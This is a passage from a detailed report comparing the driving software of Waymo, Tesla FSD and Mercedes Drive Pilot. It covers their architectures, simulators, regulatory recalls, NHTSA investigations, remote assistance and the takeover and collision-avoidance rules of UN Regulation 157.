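A separate validation layer on the car checks every trajectory the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. It is supposed to block any trajectory that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Autoware's safety gate has roughly the same job, but Waymo already uses its layer on the road and hasn't published the list of checks.

Outsiders have guessed at the details. After the 2025 post, bengravell wrote in *Waymo AI* that the validator was "presumably not learned". The guess was reasonable because hand-written rules are easier to verify, but Waymo has since described the layer as AI-based and said that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. In vionwinnie's diagram in *Architecture Overview*, the onboard models run in under 10 milliseconds and the validator has "deterministic fallbacks". Neither detail is in Waymo's 2025 or August 2026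 post.

The layer's degree of independence is also unclear. According to Waymo, the world decoder produces signals for validating trajectories, and the network's list of objects makes validation easier. If the validator relies on that list, it has the same weakness as Autoware's gate and can't catch the encoder's mistakes. This is also an inference, and Waymo may have guarded against the problem.

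### The simulator

Waymo uses closed-loop simulation, in which other traffic reacts to what the Driver does. In February 2026 it announced the Waymo World Model, a new component that generates the simulated surroundings. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos that generates interactive 3D scenes (Waymo, 2026). Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. The announcement doesn't mention radar data, although the cars have six radars.

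Engineers can control a scene by changing the car's actions, rearranging the road and the other road users, or describing what they want in words. For instance, they can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and test whether it could safely have gone first. Simulators that only reconstruct recorded scenes tend to fail in such cases, because the cameras never recorded the road from the car's new position. The World Model generates the missing view, which makes it more flexible, but the generated view might differ from the real one in ways that affect the driving.

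The value of Waymo's billions of simulated miles depends on how realistic the simulation is, and the company has published little about that. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waymo cites internal benchmarks showing "the highest level of realism to date". Its competitor Waabi reports a 99.7% score for how closely its vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving on the road. Waabi designed that test itself, so the two companies' claims can't be compared.

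### EMMA, the model that isn't in the cars

The best-known example of a Waymo research model is EMMA, which Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *EMMA*. It is an end-to-end model based on Gemini. Its inputs are video *V* from cameras around the car, a routing instruction *T*₁ such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions *T*₂, written as text. The model *G* returns the future trajectory *O*, also as text:

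*O* = *G*(*T*₁, *T*₂, *V*)

To train it for this task, the researchers needed only recordings of where cars went next, with no human labels. They also trained a version that writes out its reasoning before the trajectory. It describes the scene, gives the coordinates and behavior of important objects (for example, a pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]) and picks a general course of action, such as keeping to a low speed.

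This could make the model easier to understand than most end-to-end models. But Hwang and colleagues found that giving the trajectory before the explanation made no significant difference to quality, so the model could skip the explanation when time was short. An explanation that can come after the decision may not reliably describe how the model made it.

EMMA achieved the best planning results to date on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. The test was open-loop, as AI Engineer notes on its page about a talk by Hwang. It scored trajectories against recordings, so the model's mistakes had no effect on what happened next. Hwang and colleagues list several obstacles to using EMMA on real roads. It can't combine camera images with lidar or radar, it needs more computing power than conventional models, and testing it in a closed loop would require simulating the camera images, which also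 takes a lot of computing power.

The EMMA paper describes a research model that uses only cameras and no HD map, while Waymo's taxis use both lidar and maps. Waymo (2024) called EMMA research in the title of its announcement, and EVMagz's *Waymo Introduces Research Model EMMA for Autonomous Driving* stated at the time that Waymo had not deployed the model. But Slashdot's *Waymo Explores Using Google's Gemini To Train Its Robotaxis* quotes a report by The Verge that described EMMA as "helping Waymo's driverless vehicles make decisions". Someone who reads that report and then the paper could easily conclude that the taxis no longer need lidar and maps.

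Waymo's description of its deployed system doesn't mention EMMA. The two are easy to confuse because the system's Foundation Model also includes a vision-language model trained using Gemini, and work on EMMA may well have influenced it. But EMMA's test results don't establish how well the deployed system performs, because that system has different sensors, a map and a separate validation layer.

| Statement | What it describes | Source |
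|---|---|---|
| The car combines cameras, lidar and radar | Deployed system | Waymo |
| An HD map is one of the inputs | Deployed system | Waymo |
| A separate layer checks each trajectory | Deployed system | Waymo |
| The model needs only cameras and no HD map | Research model | Hwang and colleagues |
| The model can write out its reasoning | Research model | Hwang and colleagues |
| The validator has no learned parts | Outside guess, which Waymo has since contradicted | bengravell |
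| The onboard models run in under 10 milliseconds | Outside guess, unconfirmed | vionwinnie |

### What the school-bus recall revealed

Official files can contain details that the engineering posts leave out. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, media reports led NHTSA to open an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo explained one cause two months later in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

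The cars had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. These features had not caused cars to pass stopped school buses until Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing.

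Waymo identified the fault in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. The company knew of 12 citations but no collisions linked to the fault.

The report shows that the software predicts other vehicles' intentions, uses those predictions to judge whether the car is in the way, and then must choose between conflicting goals. Waymo did not mention any features for priority vehicles in its engineering post from the same month. It is unclear from the report whether people wrote these features as rules or the network learned them. Outsiders have only a description of the fix, unlike with Apollo's U-turn bug.

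The case also shows how easily a test result can go out of date. A tester who staged an encounter with a school bus in July 2025 could not have found this fault. By late September it was in cars on the road, because Waymo had changed a different part of the software.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025. That doesn't prove that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, so incidents had more time to accumulate afterwards. Some of the later incidents may also have had other causes.

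### What remote staff can and cannot do

One later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, the car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

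Waymo explained the role of these agents in a letter of 17 February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published. Agents respond when a car sends a request and don't watch the cars continuously. They answer a question or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car can reject their suggestions. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Its specially trained staff do have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph (about 3 km/h), but as of that letter they had used it only in training.

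According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This fits the statement that nobody is watching each car. An agent could not brake for the pedestrian either. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, or 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels about three and a half metres in 250 milliseconds, and the agent would then need time to look and respond.

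The agents advise, as Waymo says, but their advice can still determine what the car does. According to the letter, the system will refuse an unsafe path. It can do this by checking the path against what its sensors detect. In Austin the car requested a fact that it had failed to establish for itself, so it may have had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites the incident as a reason to doubt that the cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report also criticises Waymo for employing agents in the Philippines, but the agent in the Austin incident was in Michigan.

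### Freeways and closed lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones was harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents.

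Waymo attributed the fault to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error. Waymo's engineers can presumably tell which occurred, but the public report doesn't distinguish between them.

The fix in June dealt with both. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

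Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The next day a car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. By 30 November its only remedy was keeping the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The June fix didn't prevent such incidents, and outsiders can't tell whether it made them rarer without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove.

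Waymo issued another recall on the same day, concerning police directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. In August, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as its example of where vision-language models are useful. The car seems to have read the signal correctly but failed to keep acting on it. The engineering post describes what Waymo designed the model to do, but only the recall gives any idea of where the whole system fell short.

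These recalls also show that Waymo can change its stack's operating conditions very quickly. For example, a study of its cars could have included freeway driving in early November 2026 but not two weeks later.

### What Waymo has not disclosed

Waymo keeps the code and weights of its onboard models private, along with most of the data used to train them. It publishes some driving data for researchers, and Hwang and colleagues used it to test EMMA. But they found that EMMA planned better when they trained it on more of Waymo's internal data, so an outside team with the same design and only the public data would probably get a worse model.

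Waymo's standard for releasing new software is also largely hidden. Waymo says it deploys a new version only after confirming "the absence of unreasonable risk", but doesn't say what level of risk would be unreasonable. Before the school-bus recall, its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The NHTSA report doesn't include that rate or Waymo's own.

How often remote staff help is also unknown. Senator Markey asked for the number of requests per mile or per trip, and for the share that changed what the car did. Waymo replied that requests per mile had fallen and that the cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers, but it gave no figures and argued that the raw number was "not material" to judging the system. The other six companies that Markey wrote to also declined to give figures. The number matters for comparing stacks because two fleets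 could have the same crash rate, with one needing help every few miles and the other every few thousand, and the published crash records would not show the difference.

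## Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: a system known from talks, investigations and court cases

Outsiders learn about Tesla's stack mainly from talks by its engineers and from documents that regulators and trial lawyers can make the company hand over. The talks present the current design, usually with videos of it driving well. The demands for documents tend to follow crashes and often concern software that Tesla has since replaced, so the two sources rarely cover the same version.

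### Three products

Tesla offers Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which can follow a route through city streets. It also runs a robotaxi service with nobody in the driver's seat.

| Product | Level | Hardware | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 2 | Several generations, some with radar | In use on owners' cars |
| FSD (Supervised) | 2 | AI4 computer, or HW3 in older cars | On sale; version 15 is reaching its first US customers |
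| Robotaxi | 4 by design | Model Y and Cybercab | Passengers hail rides |

NHTSA distinguishes between Tesla's driver-assistance features, though news reports often call any of them "Autopilot". In its letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla for separate monthly mileage for FSD, Autopilot, Navigate on Autopilot, adaptive cruise control and manual driving.

Tesla classes FSD as Level 2, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that 1.3 million vehicles worldwide have the software. Version 15 began to reach US customers on 22 November 2026. Its neural network has about ten billion parameters, up from about one billion, and the AI4 computer is roughly five times as powerful as HW3, according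 to 网通社's *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15* (2026). Owners of HW3 cars are still waiting to hear about upgrades. Tesla skipped a question about this on its October 2026 earnings call, although it was among shareholders' top five, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

NHTSA classes the robotaxis as an automated driving system, the term for Level 3 and above, in *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). Since 3 September the fleet in Austin has included the Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A passenger therefore couldn't take over, which makes it Level 4 by design. NHTSA estimates that there are 1,000 Cybercabs, but also 1,000 robotaxis across both models, so neither number can be very exact.

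Elon Musk says the robotaxis also run version 15. If so, the same software is Level 2 in an owner's car and Level 4 in a robotaxi. SAE's definitions allow this because the level depends on what the manufacturer intends. But owners might see good results from the robotaxis and expect the same from their own cars, even though Tesla chooses the cities where the robotaxis drive and owners can use FSD in many more places. Schock (2026), in *FSD 15 ist da*, points out that the release notes for owners don't mention autonomous driving and that owners' cars still need a driver.

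### From a separate planner to one network

In public talks in 2021 and 2022, Tesla's engineers described a modular stack in which neural networks identified the car's surroundings from camera images and a separate planner decided where to drive. Elluswamy (2025) wrote in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* that Tesla had favoured this approach because it was easier to debug. By 2025, he said, a single end-to-end network had been driving the cars for "the last few years".

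He gives several reasons for the change. The first is that people's preferences are hard to write as code. One of his videos shows a car on a two-way road with a large puddle in its lane. A planner would need a number for how bad it is to drive through the puddle and another for how bad it is to enter the oncoming lane, and both would depend on how far ahead the road is clear. A network can learn this trade-off from human drivers who have faced it.

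Another reason is that modules lose information when they pass results on. Suppose the only sign of the pedestrian between the vans is a shoe visible under a bumper. A perception module may not report a person on so little evidence, and the planner would then treat the road as empty. In a single network, the same evidence can still make the car slow down. Elluswamy also says that a single network takes a predictable time to run, whereas the running time of conventional code can vary with the situation.

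The argument about lost information is strong against a stack whose modules exchange only short lists of objects, but weaker against Waymo's, whose parts exchange embeddings and are trained together. Tesla now differs less from modular companies than Elluswamy suggests when he presents it as the exception.

### Two billion numbers in, two out

The network's inputs include video from seven or eight cameras, sound, the car's own motion, and maps and navigation. According to Elluswamy, it outputs the next steering command and the next acceleration. In his example, 30 seconds of video comes to about two billion tokens, the small pieces into which a network divides its input. That is plausible, because seven 5-megapixel cameras at an assumed 30 frames per second produce about 31 billion pixels in that time, or a patch of roughly 4 × 4 pixels per token. He says his example doesn't use Tesla's exact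 settings.

With so much input and so little output, the network can easily learn to respond to the wrong cues. If branches were swaying in many of the clips where people braked, it might learn to brake for branches. Elluswamy says that Tesla addresses this with data from its fleet. The fleet supplies far more video than the company could store, so Tesla selects the unusual moments. Some cars record when a preset trigger fires or when a small network recognises a particular kind of scene. Tesla also looks for cases where the model's prediction was wrong.

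In the 2026 talk, Elluswamy showed clips of FSD driving on narrow mountain roads in China and said that Tesla had first released it there without Chinese training data. If that is right, the software can handle some roads unlike those it was trained on. But he chose the clips, so they can't show how often it fails there.

Elluswamy lists maps as an input to FSD, although people often describe it as driving without them. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked for the version of the map data at the place of each incident, and whether the data had conflicted with what the car perceived. Tesla's maps may be much simpler than Waymo's HD maps, but a tester who records only the software version could still miss a change in them.

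It is also unclear whether Tesla's stack has a separate controller that follows a finished trajectory. If the network outputs steering directly, there is no such trajectory to follow. However, NHTSA describes FSD as "projecting a path forward" and has asked for pictures of its planned path. The path might be an extra output that engineers use for checking, or Elluswamy may have simplified his description of the system.

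### How Tesla checks the network

Besides producing driving commands, Tesla's end-to-end network can identify vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, reconstruct the scene in three dimensions, and answer questions in words. If a car parks too close to another car, engineers can look at the reconstruction to see whether the network misjudged the gap. Elluswamy calls these outputs reasoning traces and says they help to guarantee the network's performance in rare situations.

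"Guarantee" seems too strong. He also says that only the control commands matter in the car and everything else is auxiliary. The network could correctly label a light as red and still drive through it, because he describes nothing that forces the two outputs to match. The extra outputs are probably most useful after a mistake, when engineers want to know what the network had recognised.

Each car also has two AI4 chips, each with its own copy of the networks, and the copies check each other. If one chip fails, the other can drive the car. This protects against hardware failure, but a mistake learned in training would be in both copies.

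Neither talk mentions a separate layer that can reject the network's commands, like the ones in Waymo's and Autoware's designs. Tesla does have other safety components that the talks don't mention. NHTSA names two, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and asks for their training data, error counts and thresholds. They appear to be learned classifiers that detect when the cameras can't see well enough.

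For testing, Tesla trained a second network to simulate the world. If *s*ₜ is the recent situation, as recorded by the cameras and other sensors, and *a*ₜ is the car's action, the two networks take turns:

*a*ₜ = *π*(*s*ₜ)

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *W*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The driving network *π* chooses an action and the simulator *W* generates what all eight cameras would record next. This is a closed-loop test, and Elluswamy says Tesla needs one because a model can score very well against recordings and still drive badly. *W* can learn from bad driving as well as good, since it only has to predict what happens next.

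In one of his examples, a car had passed too close to a pedestrian. Tesla replayed the scene with newer software, and the car began to move aside as soon as the pedestrian came into view. Engineers can also edit a scene, such as by making a car in the next lane cut in. As at Waymo, the simulator and the driving software may share blind spots, here because both learn from the same data. Neither talk includes a measure of how closely the simulator matches real roads.

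### Cameras without lidar or radar

Tesla's cars once combined cameras with radar. The company began to drop the radar in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), and FSD now relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead.

The simplest argument for this is cost. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Kurek says the company's robots rely mainly on sensors such as cameras and microphones, and must work within tight limits on power and cost. Cheaper cars also sell in larger numbers, and a larger fleet sends back more unusual video. The cost argument is weakening as lidar gets cheaper. The AI-written article *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) reports that some Chinese cars priced at around 100,000 yuan now have lidar.

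The same article also reports Musk's argument that conflicting sensors confuse the system and create more risk than a single kind of sensor would. When the radar reports an object and the cameras show an empty road, the car has to choose how to respond. It will brake for objects that aren't there if it always relies on the radar, but the radar is useless if the cameras always override it.

In principle a stack can do better by considering how reliable each sensor is at that moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a stopped car ahead are 1 to 1,000, and that the radar return is 50 times as likely if a car is there. The cameras show an empty road, which in clear weather is 100 times less likely if a car is there. The combined odds are then 1/1,000 × 50 × 1/100, or 1 to 2,000, and the stack can ignore the radar. In strong glare the cameras may show nothing whether or not a car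 is there, so their factor is close to 1. The odds are then about 1 to 20, and slowing down is sensible.

This calculation treats the two sensors' errors as independent, and it only works if the stack detects that glare has blinded the cameras. Otherwise, the stack will treat the empty picture as strong evidence of an empty road. Musk's engineering concern is therefore reasonable, since bad sensor fusion can be worse than none, but it doesn't show that a second sensor has nothing to add. A camera-only stack that detects the glare can slow down or alert the driver, but it has no other sensor to check the road.

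快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) recounts earlier reports that Tesla engineers warned Musk about rain and sunlight blinding the cameras, and that he overruled them. He reportedly wrote in a private message that high-resolution radar with vision would work better than vision alone, but that no radar was good enough at the time.

Lidar wouldn't solve everything either. Fog and dust scatter laser light too, and Waymo's cars had lidar when they drove into closed lanes. A test of the same stack with and without lidar, in the same bad weather, would help most, but nobody outside Tesla can run one on FSD.

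### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of crashes in low visibility is the closest thing to public evidence. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes, and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall (Electrek, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*). It now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

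The suspected defect is in the system that Tesla added when it removed the radar, which is meant to detect when the cameras have degraded and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, that system missed common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

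The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under the Standing General Order on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting had eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA later asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the software versions and hardware that have it. It also asked for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's contents aren't public.

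NHTSA's questions about thresholds concern a trade-off. A detector that reacts to slight haze will warn drivers and slow the car unnecessarily, but one with a higher threshold will miss more cases of real blindness. The agency asked about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false alarms. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

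The investigation gives some support to the case against relying on cameras alone, because it describes crashes in the conditions where cameras are weak. But it can't be used to calculate a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all crashes consistently, and NHTSA thinks some may have gone unreported. The investigation is still open, so NHTSA has not concluded that there is a defect.

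### Red lights and oncoming lanes

FSD can also make mistakes when visibility is good. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD breaking traffic laws. The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports were about cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. By December it had 62 complaints from the public, 14 reports filed under the Standing General Order, and media reports.

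In some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped first and then driven on while the light was still red. Detecting the light too late wouldn't explain these cases. The network might have misread the light, applied a signal meant for another lane, or recognised the red light and proceeded anyway. Tesla can probably distinguish these possibilities using the network's extra outputs. NHTSA asked for that information, covering what the car perceived, planned and showed the driver, starting 30 seconds before each violation.

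Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem was repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there, but the public file doesn't include the details. Retraining the network on such intersections might improve its driving elsewhere, but correcting the map of Joppa would help only in Joppa. A tester who saw a Tesla stop at the red light there today couldn't tell which kind of fix Tesla had made.

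The investigation covers every version of FSD, including the early "Beta" releases, so it doesn't tie the failures to any one design. NHTSA is separately deciding whether to investigate the robotaxis, after a petitioner sent it three videos in September 2026 as evidence that the cars exceed speed limits in school zones.

### Whether the driver is watching

With a Level 2 system, the human driver is supposed to catch such mistakes, and NHTSA is asking whether FSD gives drivers enough opportunity to do so. A driver who sees the car stop at a red light has little reason to expect it to set off again, and may have only a moment to react when it does.

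NHTSA suspects that some of the drivers in the nine visibility crashes didn't know FSD wasn't working well, or didn't know that they were responsible for stepping in. It listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each one implies more automation than the system has. When somebody asked whether they could text while using FSD version 14.2.1, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Another post included a video of a driver making espresso. NHTSA has also asked Tesla which activities and hand positions it considers acceptable.

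The Benavides trial dealt with the same problem on a much older product. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h), according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

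In August 2025 jurors held Tesla 33% responsible, and the company faces a judgment of about $243 million (Claims Journal, 2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and reporters expected Tesla to appeal. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs' two main arguments about the design were that Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and that its checks on the driver's attention were too weak.

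The verdict suggests that the jury accepted both theories, neither of which concerns how well the car's software recognised the SUV. A stack with perfectly documented operating conditions can still be dangerous if drivers can switch it on anywhere. But the evidence covers only Autopilot as it was in 2019. The car was built before Tesla dropped radar, so the crash isn't evidence against the camera-only design, and its attention checks may have little in common with those in version 15.

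A driver can also override the automation without meaning to. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that investigators found the driver of a Tesla Model 3 that hit a house in Texas and killed a woman had fully pressed the accelerator, overriding the system. A record that lists driver assistance as active shortly before a crash therefore doesn't establish that the software was controlling the car's speed.

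### Which version, on which date

Tesla updates its cars remotely, so the stack in a parked car can change overnight. Some of the changes that would affect how to read a visibility crash are public:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla starts to drop radar and adds detection of degraded cameras |
| 2024 | The "FSD Degraded" alert turns from red to yellow and loses its chime |
| After June 2024 | Tesla updates the detection system, on a date NHTSA did not know in March 2026 |
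| December 2024 | Version 13.2.1 changes how the car deals with blocked cameras |
| November 2026 | Version 15 brings a much larger network |

The fatal crash of November 2023 came before all of these except the first. The Mcity researchers tested version 12.5.5, and by December 2025 Tesla was offering demonstration rides in version 14.2, its latest (Tesla, 2025). A statement such as "Teslas can't see in glare" mixes evidence from several of these stacks.

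The date alone isn't enough to identify the version either. Tesla releases updates in stages, so two cars of the same model could have different software on the same day. They could also have the same version number on different computers. Across its two letters, NHTSA asks for the FSD version, the car's general software version, the hardware and the map data. These four details are a good minimum for any researcher to include when reporting a result on FSD.

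The public crash data usually don't include this information. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports of crashes with driver assistance, about 85% of the industry's total, and redacts the software version and the description of the crash in almost all of them. Other large carmakers, such as Ford and Toyota, redact hardly any descriptions. Tesla's high total partly reflects how much people use its systems. Without the software versions, though, outsiders can't check whether an update made a certain kind of crash rarer. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which the cars were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and Tesla redacted the reasons.

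Outside researchers can learn more about the system by buying a car, recording its software version and examining its computer. They may find components that Tesla hasn't mentioned, or show that a particular trick fools the cameras. But even with a complete copy of the network's weights, they couldn't readily explain why the car braked, and the next update could replace those weights.

Findings about Tesla's hardware should last longer than findings about its software. An update can't add a missing radar, so a weakness in dense fog may well persist through many versions. A mistake at one intersection might disappear in a week, but it might also come back. Tesla often uses "regressions" as a measure of performance in its internal documents, and in software a regression usually means that something that used to work no longer does. NHTSA has asked Tesla how it defines the term.

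## Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot: a system described through its approval

Much of what outsiders know about Tesla's stack came out after crashes. Drive Pilot, by contrast, went through official checks before it went on sale in Germany, because Mercedes needed approval from the country's Federal Motor Transport Authority. The public rules for that approval set out in detail what the system had to do, such as how long it had to keep driving after a takeover request, but they reveal little about how its software worked.

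### Sensors, map and backups

Drive Pilot added several sensors to those used by Mercedes's ordinary driver assistance. Mercedes-Benz's *The front runner in automated driving and safety technologies* (2022) lists a lidar in the radiator grille, a camera in the rear window, microphones and a wetness sensor in a wheel arch. The rear camera and microphones helped detect the lights and sirens of emergency vehicles. Cameras in the door mirrors detected lane markings, and a stereo camera faced forward.

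A positioning system on the roof, much more accurate than ordinary satellite navigation, worked with an HD map to place the car in its lane to within a few centimetres. HERE Technologies supplied the map, as it announced in *Mercedes-Benz deploys HERE HD Live Map for DRIVE PILOT system* (2021). Each car stored a copy and updated it from Mercedes's servers. The map also included information about crashes and roadworks, and it helped the car track its position when shadows or dirt affected a sensor.

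At Level 3 the driver may be reading when something breaks, so the car has to remain controllable for several seconds without the driver's help. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Redundancy for safe conditionally automated driving* (2022), Drive Pilot had duplicated braking and a second battery, steering motor and set of wheel-speed sensors. It also ran important calculations twice. The mix of cameras, radar and lidar provided another kind of backup.

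Mercedes considers lidar essential at Level 3 and above, which is the opposite of Tesla's position. This was the company's own judgement, since the approval rules specify how far a car must be able to detect other road users but leave the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. In its announcements, Mercedes said much less about the software, and didn't explain how the software chose a trajectory or how much of it was learned.

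### Ten seconds to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for "automated lane keeping systems", the category that covers Drive Pilot. Mercedes got its first approval in December 2021 under an earlier version, so some details may have differed.

Suppose Drive Pilot is doing 60 km/h in heavy traffic, and the driver is watching a film on the car's display when a downpour starts. Under the 2023 text, the takeover works like this:

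1. The system detects the rain and issues a takeover request, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. The film stops automatically.
2. The system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it generally must not stop unless the traffic requires it.
3. Within four seconds, the warning becomes more insistent and includes a vibration or something else the driver can feel.
4. If the driver takes hold of the wheel, the system checks that they are paying attention, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors, and then switches off. It must not switch to another function that keeps steering, so the driver now has full control.
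5. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts an emergency stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s².
6. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The hazard lights stay on, and the car can't move again without the driver.

At 60 km/h, the car would travel about 167 metres in those ten seconds and another 35 metres while braking at 4 m/s². At 95 km/h, the total would be about 350 metres.

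The timing depends on the reason for the request. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver doesn't respond. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately.

The driver may read but not sleep. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt, the system must request a takeover. It must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a warning and, within 15 seconds, requests a takeover. Because it then waits at least ten seconds, a driver could pass out 55 seconds or more before the car begins to stop, and the system has to drive safely throughout.

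A system limited to 60 km/h may make an emergency stop in its lane, but a faster one must be able to change lanes during the stop to reach a safer place, such as the hard shoulder. The later, 95 km/h version of Drive Pilot should therefore have had this ability, although Mercedes mentioned only a controlled stop in its announcement.

### The careful driver

The regulation's general rule is that the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It then makes this more precise for particular situations. When a slower car cuts in, for example, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, *TTC*, is long enough:

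*TTC* > *v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here *v* is the difference in speed between the two cars. The first term is the time needed if the car brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match, and the second allows for a delay. If Drive Pilot is doing 60 km/h and the other car 40 km/h, the threshold is about 0.8 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. Under the regulation, this is measured when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, and the sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that.

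The rules also require the car, when travelling at up to 60 km/h, to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h with nothing blocking the view. This requirement does not cover a pedestrian who steps out from between two vans, which could happen in a motorway jam if someone got out of a vehicle.

Where the regulation sets no specific rule, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. As guidance, the regulation includes two mathematical models of such a driver. They cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals an obstacle, and the car ahead brakes hard.

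The first model only reacts. In a cut-in, it notices the other car once that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels 19 metres before it begins to slow down. If the model driver crashes in a simulation, the collision counts as unpreventable.

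The second model anticipates. It calculates two risk scores between 0 and 1, a precautionary score *P* and a critical score *C*, from the distance and speeds of the two cars. It then brakes, in m/s², at

*b* = 4*P* if *C* = 0

*b* = 4 + 2*C* if *C* > 0

The model slows gently when a gap starts to look short and brakes at up to 6 m/s² when a collision is close. Its software is public, so outsiders can calculate which collisions it would classify as preventable.

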